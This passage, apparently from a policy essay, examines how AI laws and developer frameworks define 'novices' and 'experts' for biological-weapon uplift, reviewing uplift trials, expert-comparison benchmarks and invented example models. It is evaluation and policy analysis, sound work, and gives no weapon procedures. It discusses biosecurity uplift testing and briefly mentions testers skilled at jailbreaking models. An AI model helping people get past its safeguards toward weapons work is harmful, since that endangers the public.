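The developers' labels are imprecise. OpenAI defines a "novice" only by training. Anthropic's lower threshold covers "individuals or groups" but doesn't specify how much time or money they have. METR shows that a threshold can be much more exact. One version of its template sets a cyberattack tier at solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This specifies the expert's rank within the field, the length of the task and how often the model must succeed.

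For weapons, an assessor has to specify at least six attributes of the person: field of training, hands-on experience, time, money, team size and skill at using AI. Changing any one of them can change whether the person counts as a novice or an expert.

Suppose someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry wants to grow a virus. This person has never worked with living cells, has six months of free evenings and $10,000, works alone and uses chatbots with average skill. The degree is enough for Anthropic's lower threshold. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends on whether chemistry is "relevant" to growing a virus, since a chemist learns to measure accurately and handle hazardous materials but not to keep cells alive. Under the executive order, the chemist is a non-expert if expertise means training in the weapon's own field, but an expert if any science degree is enough.

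| Attribute | Change to the chemist | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Field of training | The task becomes making a nerve agent | The degree is now plainly relevant, so OpenAI's "novice" fits, and a careless assessor might write "expert" |
| Hands-on experience | Five years as a technician in a virology laboratory | A novice by degree, but close to an expert at the bench |
| Time | Five years of full-time work | A novice at the start and possibly not at the end |
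| Money | $5 million | Still a novice, but one who can pay for other people's expertise |
| Team size | A virologist joins | The chemist is a novice and the team isn't |
| Skill at using AI | Years of practice at getting round chatbots' safeguards | A novice in biology and an expert in AI |

Hands-on experience is the easiest attribute to miss, because application forms and job titles record degrees. The technician and the original chemist have the same qualification, but a model's explanation of why cells in a dish died might save the chemist a month, while it adds little to what the technician already knows.

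Time matters more than the short phrases in the frameworks suggest. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports, from consultations with biosecurity specialists, that models could contribute to CBRN risk mostly by assisting with long processes over repeated interactions. It lists as an uncertainty how long a person needs access before the model makes a difference. A chemist with one afternoon is therefore a different reference actor from an otherwise identical chemist with a year. An assessor should also classify each person as a novice or an expert at the start of the work. Otherwise, a model that turned novices into experts would appear to have helped no novices.

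Money and team size are hard to separate from training, since a person can hire the expertise they lack. Anthropic's higher threshold sensibly describes the whole team, including its budget and its recent PhDs. The lower threshold's phrase "groups with basic technical backgrounds" is less clear. In a team of four chemists and one virologist, the phrase could describe most of the members or none of them. It is safer to classify a team by its most skilled member in each relevant field, because the others will ask that person for help.

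How much skill with AI matters depends on whether the assessment includes the model's safeguards. Anthropic found that experts need significant effort to discover a universal jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's protections, and that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. A chemist who can't find one may get nothing from a model that would have been very helpful without safeguards. The executive order's definition counted a model's abilities even if safeguards were meant to block them, so an assessor applying it would have tested the chemist with a model that had no safeguards. Some skill matters even then, because a person who asks better questions and notices wrong answers gets more from the same model.

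An assessor could describe the novice in one sentence: "a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry and no experience with living cells, working alone in the evenings for six months with $10,000 and average skill with chatbots". This is clumsier than "novice", but another assessor could use it to recruit the same kind of person and get a comparable result.

### Labels that go wrong

The most common mistake is to call undergraduates in the relevant field "ordinary persons". A biology undergraduate can search a database of papers and follow most of a methods section. If a developer showed that such students could find some information and then described it as accessible to an ordinary person, it would be applying SB 1047's exclusion much more broadly than the wording allows. Using these students to represent non-experts also distorts measurements of uplift, since they may gain far more from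 a model than people outside the field do.

Readers of system cards make a related mistake when they apply findings about people with some training to the general public. When Anthropic reports that a model could help someone with "a basic technical background", it means roughly a science graduate. Even if graduates gain little in testing, the public might gain less, or might gain more if the model helps mainly by explaining things well.

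A doctorate doesn't settle whether someone is a novice or an expert either. Under Anthropic's higher threshold, a recent PhD supports the team that still needs a specialist, while under OpenAI's the same person could be the expert. Neither threshold gives an assessor a reason to treat someone with a doctorate in astronomy as an expert in viruses.

Finally, companies hire people skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards and sometimes call them experts. Their failure to get dangerous biological information from a model is evidence about its safeguards. Unless they also know virology, they are poor judges of whether any information they do get is as good as a virologist's advice.

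## Testing a model with novices and against experts

An assessor who has described a novice precisely enough to recruit one can test a model in two ways. One is a human uplift study, which the EU Code lists among its testing methods. The other is an expert comparison, which compares the model's answers with those of specialists. Anthropic uses both in biology, comparing a model's knowledge with that of experts and its usefulness with that of the "most easily accessible alternative", the internet.

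### How each test works

In a human uplift study, the organisers recruit people who fit the description of the assisted person and randomly assign each to one of two groups. One group gets the baseline, usually the internet without AI tools, and the other gets the baseline plus the model. Both groups attempt the same task in the same amount of time. Graders who don't know which group produced which result score the work, and the difference between the groups' scores estimates U(p), the uplift for that kind of person. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more able or more determined, so comparing them with people who don't could overstate the uplift.

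An expert comparison uses specialists instead of novices. The organisers write questions and have specialists answer them under fixed conditions, typically with the internet and a time limit but no AI. The model answers the same questions, and the organisers compare the scores. In the earlier notation, this compares Q(M) with Q(e). In another version, instead of answering set questions, specialists work with the model on a problem in their own field and rate its help.

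An uplift study is suitable evidence for the executive order's phrase about non-experts, and a comparison with experts is suitable for SB 53's phrase about expert-level assistance. Depending on whom the organisers recruit, an uplift study can also cover the EU Code's "malicious actors" and help to show whether a model contributes "materially" under SB 53.

SB 1047's "ordinary person" doesn't match either test, but the group without the model can still provide evidence. Its results show what people with that background found and used on the internet, which is roughly what the bill's exclusion covers. For this evidence to apply, the participants would have to resemble the general public, which they seldom do.

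### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants worked there in four-hour sessions over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The organisers advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. The participants are non-experts on most readings of the order, but few resemble an ordinary person.

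An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet group could search, read forums and watch videos, but the organisers blocked all known AI tools. The language-model group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

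The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four in the model group (5.2%). The model group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, this interval corresponds to a rate with models between about 1.6% and 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

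The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the organisers had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The panel's predictions were too high for both groups, which is a reason not to accept specialists' guesses about novices in place of a trial.

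The results for individual tasks are more informative. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and less likely to arise by chance. But this was one of several comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can unbalance the groups. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis of all five tasks. They estimate that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

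People with models also got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them started the tasks. These results are better evidence of a lower "barrier of entry" than the completion rates are, because a model can lower the barrier even for novices who never finish. But the order also requires the barrier to be lowered "substantially", and an average factor of 1.42 is weak evidence of that, since the true factor could easily be 1, which would mean no effect.

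An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people who had only the internet. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gain much more from models when the task is to answer questions on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of people who reported little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the study jointly. Ten participants came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months, they did written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating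 between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, with or without models.

Having people alternate between working with and without a model removes the effect of differences in ability, because it compares each person with themselves. But the order isn't random, and what someone learns from the model on one task may improve their work without it on the next.

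Across all the tasks, models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a related test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%.

The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem on which people scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what the models could add. If so, the result illustrates how strongly uplift depends on the baseline. But the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

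Four of the test sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% in virology and 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens, but they did worse in molecular biology, with 25.3% to 32.5%. The result reading of SB 53 would require comparing a novice with the model to an expert without it, and the models of mid-2025 often passed that test on written questions. Time may explain part of the novices' lead, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

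The 5.1% score in virology also bears on SB 1047. The participants from English and philosophy are the closest these experiments come to ordinary people, and with the internet alone they could answer hardly any of the questions. Ten people, some of whom may have had experience testing language models, aren't a sample of the public, but a developer would still have trouble using this result to show that the answers were reasonably accessible to an ordinary person.

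Most participants with models (89.6%) did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure includes anyone who didn't mention the subject, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure matters more under SB 53 than under the order, whose definition disregarded safeguards.

Older studies also mostly tested written work. Hong and colleagues describe a group of studies as testing written planning and information retrieval, including two from 2024 by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND and by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources, the other also had Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.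 Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

### Differences, ratios and odds

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers with wrong ones instead of with all answers. At 5% accuracy there are 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. That fits the reported rise to "over 17%". Using 17%, the two simpler measures are:

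difference = 17% − 5% = 12 percentage points

ratio = 17% / 5% = 3.4

Novices with models were therefore about 3.4 times as accurate, but they got more than four answers in five wrong. If the starting point is 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27%.

The choice of measure can change which study appears to show more uplift. The last row of the table below applies the same odds ratio of 4.16 to an invented starting point.

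| Comparison | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | About 12 points | About 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
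| A rare success (invented) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | About 4 |

The difference is almost the same for growing cells and the average written task, but the ratios are very different. In the invented case, success becomes about four times as likely, yet only three more people in a thousand succeed. Whether that is a "substantial" or "significant" lowering of a barrier depends on how many people try and what happens when someone succeeds.

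A ratio alone can therefore mislead. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found that non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That would fit a rise from 2% to nearly 10% or from 18% to nearly 90%. An assessor should ask for the success rates with and without the model before deciding how much it lowers the barrier.

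### Models against specialists

The Virology Capabilities Test, created by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known expert comparison in this field. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Experts, who could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, averaged 22.1%. Anthropic reports scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score on the questions without images as 52%, against an expert reference of 21.1%.

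The experts' average is low partly because the scoring gives credit only when every statement in a question is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78^6, or about 22%. For a model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time, the chance is 0.91^6, or about 57%. A 13-point advantage on each statement becomes a score about 2.5 times as high. Strict scoring is defensible because one bad decision can ruin an experiment, but the higher score doesn't mean the model knows 2.5 times as much as the virologist.

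Small gaps between models' scores mean even less. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, the order of two models reversed. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% and Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the older version, but they scored 59% and 55% respectively on the updated one.

For SB 53, these scores are good evidence that models can match specialists on many questions about laboratory work. But giving assistance involves more than picking out true statements, because it also requires explaining an answer and noticing when the user has asked the wrong question. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a closer measure, describing models as up to 90% better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments.

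Anthropic also has specialists try to plan a catastrophic attack with a model and then score its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. A score of 3 means it gave "expert-level, operationally specific guidance", like that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it gave rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The wording for a score of 3 is close to SB 53's phrase, so this rating is the most direct test of that standard.

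Most biologists have rated the models below 3, the score for a model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate Mythos Preview. Their median score was 2, and only two of the biology experts gave it a 3. The biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 was also 2 (Anthropic). Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0. The median of those three ratings is 3 and the average is 2, so with so few raters, whether the model looks expert-level depends on which summary is used.

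Mythos 5.1 scored 2.6 times as high as virologists in an exam, while the median biologist rated its help 2, one level below "expert-level". Both results can be right, because the exam consists of separate questions while the rating covers a long project, in which poor judgement about what to try next counts heavily. The median of 2 would give a developer only a weak argument that its model falls outside SB 53, because the statute's definition doesn't require a model's help to be expert-level on average. A median across whole scenarios can hide a case where the model gave one virologist expert-level help with the one step that matters. Ratings for each step would be more useful, though a single high rating may just come from a generous rater.

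### Trials with trained specialists

Specialists can also receive the help. In a trial for its April 2026 system card, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. None had a background in weapons or biodefence. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
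|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. Comparisons between the models are less reliable. The older Opus 4.5 looks better than Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

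Whether the biologists gained uplift depends on the measure. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none of the protocols would have worked as written, and the uplift measured by chance of success was zero. Measured by number of mistakes, the biologists with Mythos Preview did about a third better than those with Opus 4.6. The number of mistakes seems the better guide under SB 53, because a model only has to contribute. A virologist who can fix two mistakes but not six is much closer to a result with the better protocol.

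In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological agent. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so the graders had to judge the uplift themselves.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compared how well specialists and generalists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each of the five teams paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests the model largely makes up for missing specialist knowledge. But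 all five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Five teams are also too few to show that the gap has closed.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers two similar exercises with 16 participants each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main results. In one exercise, 13 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts in the relevant viruses.

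Asking participants what they could have done without a model is a poor substitute for a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without models grew more confident over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models grew less confident that the models were helping (Hong and colleagues). "Impossible without the model" may also mean only that 16 hours was too short. The graders' estimate in working days is more useful because it describes time saved, and a model is most likely to help an expert by saving time.

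In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. Such attackers are malicious actors under the Code, but they may be experts, so the judgement would count for less under the order's example, which concerns non-experts. The judgement also rests on small groups and expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

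### Why the results disagree

Novices with models beat experts on written virology questions, but novices who used models in a laboratory gained little or nothing that the organisers could measure with confidence. The obvious explanation is that keeping cells alive takes manual skill as well as a good plan. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern among professional scientists, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

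Manual skill explains less of the laboratory result than it first appeared to. In one of the trial's tasks, participants had to choose materials and a method, which needs only a computer, and then do the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the failures came from the manual work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part is therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

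Those 29 may also have been more careful, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else. As an upper limit, if all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Much of the shortfall therefore came from bad choices at the computer, and the participants' conversations with the models contained a lot of wrong advice.

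According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The laboratory trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help novices. Active Site recommends repeating such studies regularly, but a trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and by then newer models are in use. An exam is much quicker. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and it outscored every earlier model they had tested on three of four sets of knowledge questions (SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Developers who must assess a model before release will therefore usually have recent comparisons with experts but old evidence about novices.

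Novices also don't get a model's best performance. In molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2% (Zhang and colleagues). In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although judging whether cells are healthy is largely a visual skill. A model also does better on exam questions than it would with a novice, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and a novice may not know what to ask. Anthropic found a similar problem with Mythos 5.1. Users caught the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it and otherwise carried them forward.

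Using the model more doesn't always help novices. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better on exam questions, but Hong and colleagues found that heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells in the laboratory. Deferring works when the model is usually right, and the models of 2025 were often wrong about the choices that mattered in the laboratory. An assessor worried about a determined attacker should recruit novices with serious practice using language models, because a test of novices with four hours of training probably understates what such an attacker could achieve.

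Expert comparisons can mislead in the opposite direction if the experts answer questions outside their own speciality. UK AISI found that models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%. The experts behind that baseline had PhDs in biology or chemistry, or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy (UK AISI). They scored only 38% in biology by one of the institute's figures and 40–50% by another. A plant biologist may know little about viruses, so a low average partly reflects how broad biology is.

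The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which novices reached 41.3%, avoids this problem by giving each expert questions from their own area. The experts' median score was still below 31%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. On the virology test, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists even within their own sub-areas. If "expert" in SB 53 means a specialist in the field each step belongs to, these two tests are much better evidence of expert-level help than a score above the average biologist's.

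## Three imaginary models judged under each text

Real trials leave so much uncertain that it can be hard to tell whether two legal texts treat a model differently or only seem to because the evidence is weak. Imaginary models avoid this problem because their facts are fixed.

All the figures in this section are invented. They come from an imagined trial in which novices and specialists attempt a stand-in task, harmless laboratory work that resembles a step towards a biological weapon. The novices have had no scientific training since school, and the specialists are practising virologists. Everyone has the internet and textbooks but no AI model other than the one being tested.

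Model A coaches people patiently, at the level of a good introductory textbook. Model B gives better advice than most specialists would, but only specialists can follow it. Model C explains specialist papers that are free to download but that an ordinary person couldn't readily find.

| Model | Novices' success | Specialists' success | Largest gain | Share of that group's successes that depend on the model |
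|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% → 20% | 40% → 40% | 15 points | 75% |
| B | 5% → 5% | 40% → 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| C | 5% → 12% | 40% → 40% | 7 points | 58% |

The last column is the gain divided by the success rate with the model. With Model A, 20 novices in 100 succeed. Five would have succeeded anyway, so the other 15 (75%) needed the model. This assumes the model never makes someone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Model B has the largest gain but the smallest share, because specialists already do well without it.

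Assume also that each model is large enough for every text to apply, that users can get its help despite any safeguards, and that the resulting attack would meet every casualty threshold.

### The results

Each answer depends on the words in brackets. "Probably" means that one reading is better but a court could choose another, and "arguable" means that the text leaves the answer open.

| Text and question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
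|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: would the model materially enable the harm, using information an ordinary person couldn't reasonably get elsewhere? | Arguable ("information") | Probably yes ("enabled") | Probably yes ("ordinary person") |
| Executive order: does the model perform very well at a task that poses a serious risk, for example by making weapons much easier for non-experts? | Yes ("substantially") | Probably yes ("such as by") | Arguable ("substantially") |
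| SB 53: would the model contribute materially by giving help as good as a specialist's, in a form that isn't already public? | Probably no ("expert-level") | Yes ("expert-level") | Arguable ("substantially similar form") |
| AI Act, recital 110: does the model pose a CBRN risk, for example by making entry easier for anyone? | Yes ("lowered") | Probably yes ("such as") | Yes ("lowered") |
| EU Code: does the model help to enable an attack, for example by making one significantly easier for malicious actors or significantly more harmful? | Yes ("significantly") | Yes ("malicious actors") | Arguable ("significantly") |

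Recital 110 is the easiest text to satisfy because it specifies neither a person nor a minimum size for the change (European Commission online copy). Even Model C's seven points count. But the recital imposes no duty of its own.

### Model A: many more novices succeed with ordinary help

Model A meets the test in the Biden Administration's executive order but not the one in SB 53. The order's weapons example is about non-experts, and Model A makes them four times as likely to succeed. Model A also meets the order's requirement of "high levels of performance", though a developer might object that this sounds like more than textbook-quality coaching. The task here is teaching, and a model that quadruples beginners' success does it very well, even if a virologist would learn nothing from it.

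The coaching probably isn't expert-level under SB 53, because virologists who graded it would find that a competent student could have given it. A court might conclude otherwise if it judged the months of coaching as a whole. The 15 extra successes per hundred novices are good evidence of a material contribution, but not of the coaching's quality.

SB 1047 is harder to apply. Model A clearly enables harm, since three-quarters of the successful novices would have failed without it. But the exclusion may still apply, because every fact the model provides is in a textbook that an ordinary person can borrow and follow. The Attorney General could answer that the model also helps a novice work out what went wrong in their own experiment, such as why a dish has gone cloudy, which no textbook does.

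One reader of *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a model that explains biology well to a gifted teacher who posts videos online and isn't liable when a viewer uses them to make a weapon. Another replied that if the teacher had given that viewer personal lessons, it would be reasonable to check whether the teacher was an accomplice. Model A is closer to the personal lessons, because it responds to each novice's mistakes. But the exclusion covers only "information", so the result depends on whether a diagnosis of one person's mistake is information that the person could have got from a book.

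### Model B: every text probably covers it, for different reasons

SB 53 covers Model B most directly. The model's advice is better than most specialists would give, it raises specialists' success by 20 points, and nobody has published it elsewhere.

Model B doesn't fit the executive order's weapons example, because non-experts gain nothing from it. It probably meets the definition anyway, because "such as by" makes help for non-experts only one example of a serious risk. Recital 110 probably covers Model B for a similar reason. It mentions barriers to entry only as an example of CBRN risk, so the model could still count even though a virologist with a 40% chance of success has arguably already got past the barrier.

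The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) refers to "malicious actors", which includes malicious virologists. Its other limb, on increased impact, would need different evidence, because the invented trial measures how often specialists succeed, not how many people each attack could harm.

A signatory to the Code also has to consider how many malicious novices and specialists there might be. If equal numbers of each tried, Model B would add more successes than Model A (20 per hundred specialists against 15 per hundred novices). Model A would add more if there were fewer than three specialists for every four novices. There are probably far fewer, so Model A may add more successful attacks even though Model B gives better advice. A signatory would still have to consider whether the specialists' attacks would be worse.

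Under SB 1047, the result for Model B depends on when the model is judged. Section 22603(b), as the California Legislature passed it, would have required the developer to assess before release whether the model was "reasonably capable" of materially enabling a critical harm. Model B probably meets that test, because 20 of every 100 specialists succeed only with its help.

The same figures are less useful to the Attorney General after an attack. If a specialist used Model B and succeeded, the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three, and a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The Attorney General would need evidence about that particular specialist, such as chat records showing that the model solved a problem the specialist had failed to solve for two years. The chance is 75% for a novice who used Model A and 58% for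 one who used Model C. SB 1047 would therefore have been easier to enforce after an attack by a novice than after one by a specialist, even though Model B has the largest gain in percentage points.

*My takes on SB 1047*, whose author had checked some of the legal terms with a law professor, suggests a stricter measure of "materially". On that view, a model that halves the cost of making a bioweapon probably doesn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double, while one that cuts the cost a hundredfold probably does. If attackers can keep trying and every attempt costs the same, the average number of attempts per success is 1 divided by the success rate:

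Model A: 20 attempts → 5, a fourfold cut

Model B: 2.5 attempts → 1.7, a 1.5-fold cut

Model C: 20 attempts → 8.3, a 2.4-fold cut

By this measure Model B falls short, Model C barely passes the point the author thought too low, and Model A is somewhere in the large gap between the two examples. But the measure suits a patient attacker with plenty of money. Someone whose first failure might attract the police can't count on a second attempt, so the chance of success on one try matters more. The author also says that a model probably counts if it gives advice that human experts would refuse to give, so Model B could still count.

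### Model C: public papers that few people can use

SB 1047's exclusion probably doesn't protect Model C, because an ordinary person couldn't readily find the papers. The papers count as public under SB 53's exclusion, but a plain explanation may not be "substantially similar" in form to a technical paper.

The trial doesn't settle this, because the rise from 5% to 12% has two possible causes. Model C may have led novices to papers they would never have found, or it may have explained papers they couldn't understand. A third group of novices, given the papers but not the model, would help separate the two.

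| Success of novices who have only the papers | What Model C added | SB 1047's exclusion | SB 53's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | It found the papers | Probably fails | Probably applies |
| 8% | It found the papers (3 points) and explained them (4 points) | Probably fails | Arguable |
| 5% | It explained the papers | Probably fails | Probably fails |

This is only indirect evidence for SB 53, because the test in AGORA's copy of the law is about the form of the information, not its effect on readers. An assessor should also check how much the model's answers differ from the papers. If the exclusion doesn't apply, Model C's help must still be expert-level. An explanation as accurate and clear as a virologist's would probably qualify, even though virologists gain nothing from it.

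The executive order has no exclusion for public information, so the result depends on whether a seven-point rise in novices' success rate is a "substantial" drop in the barrier for non-experts. There are reasonable arguments that it is, because novices become more than twice as likely to succeed, and that it isn't, because 88% of them still fail.

For a signatory to the EU Code, the answer depends on the tiers it has set. Model C reaches a tier that begins when a model doubles novices' success, but falls three points short of one that begins at a gain of ten points. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. A margin of three points would bring Model C into the ten-point tier too. Model A reaches both tiers without any margin.

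### Changing one fact at a time

Changing one fact can alter the answer under one text without altering it under the others.

In the first variation, the novices in the trial are biology graduates with the same success rates as before. Only the answers under the executive order become less certain. Model A goes from a clear yes to a probable yes, because the order leaves open whether a science graduate is a non-expert. For Model C, the meaning of "non-experts" is now an open question, as the meaning of "substantially" already was.

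The graduates' training doesn't affect whether the help is expert-level under SB 53, and a malicious graduate is still a malicious actor under the EU Code. SB 1047's exclusion is also unaffected, even if the graduates could have found Model C's papers themselves, because the exclusion depends on what an ordinary person could get. But the trial becomes weaker evidence of whether the exclusion applies, since its internet-only group now shows what biology graduates can find rather than ordinary people.

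Next, let a specialist join a team of novices, and assume that the team does as well as its most skilled member.

| Model | Novices alone | Team with a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% → 20% | 40% → 40% |
| B | 5% → 5% | 40% → 60% |
| C | 5% → 12% | 40% → 40% |

The specialist can supply everything that Models A and C could have added. If such a team carried out an attack, the developer of either model would have a good defence under SB 1047, because the model didn't enable anything, and under SB 53, because it didn't contribute materially. A reader of *My takes on SB 1047* similarly argued that a model's explanation of jargon probably wasn't a material contribution if the attacker could easily have hired an unscrupulous expert at a reasonable price. In this example, the hired expert would raise the chance of success to 40%, compared with only 12% for Model C.

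Before release, though, a developer has to consider all the likely attackers, not just one team. If half of them had a specialist, Model A's average gain would fall from 15 points to 7.5, about the same as Model C's original gain. The order's example would still cover Model A, because novices without a specialist would gain as much as before.

The novices could do nothing with Model B's advice themselves, but with the model they belong to a team with a 60% chance of success. Because the specialist turns the advice into results, it is simpler to treat the team as expert and rely on "such as by" than to argue, as a prosecutor might, that the model has lowered the barrier for the non-experts.

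Finally, suppose that a free older model already gives the same help. It is a foundation model, but its developer trained it from scratch with too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it. Each new model then adds nothing to anyone's chance of success, and the texts disagree more than before.

Under SB 1047, the developers of all three new models would probably be safe. An ordinary person could get Model A's coaching and Model C's explanations from the older model, so the exclusion applies to both. It may not apply to Model B, because an ordinary person couldn't make sense of its advice. But a specialist would have done just as well with the older model, so Model B probably enables nothing.

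The exclusion doesn't change any of the results under SB 53, because the older system is a foundation model and doesn't count as a public source. A developer could argue under another part of the definition that a model can't "materially contribute" if an attacker could have used a free one instead. Accepting that argument would largely defeat the legislature's decision to leave foundation models out of the exclusion, so Model B probably still counts.

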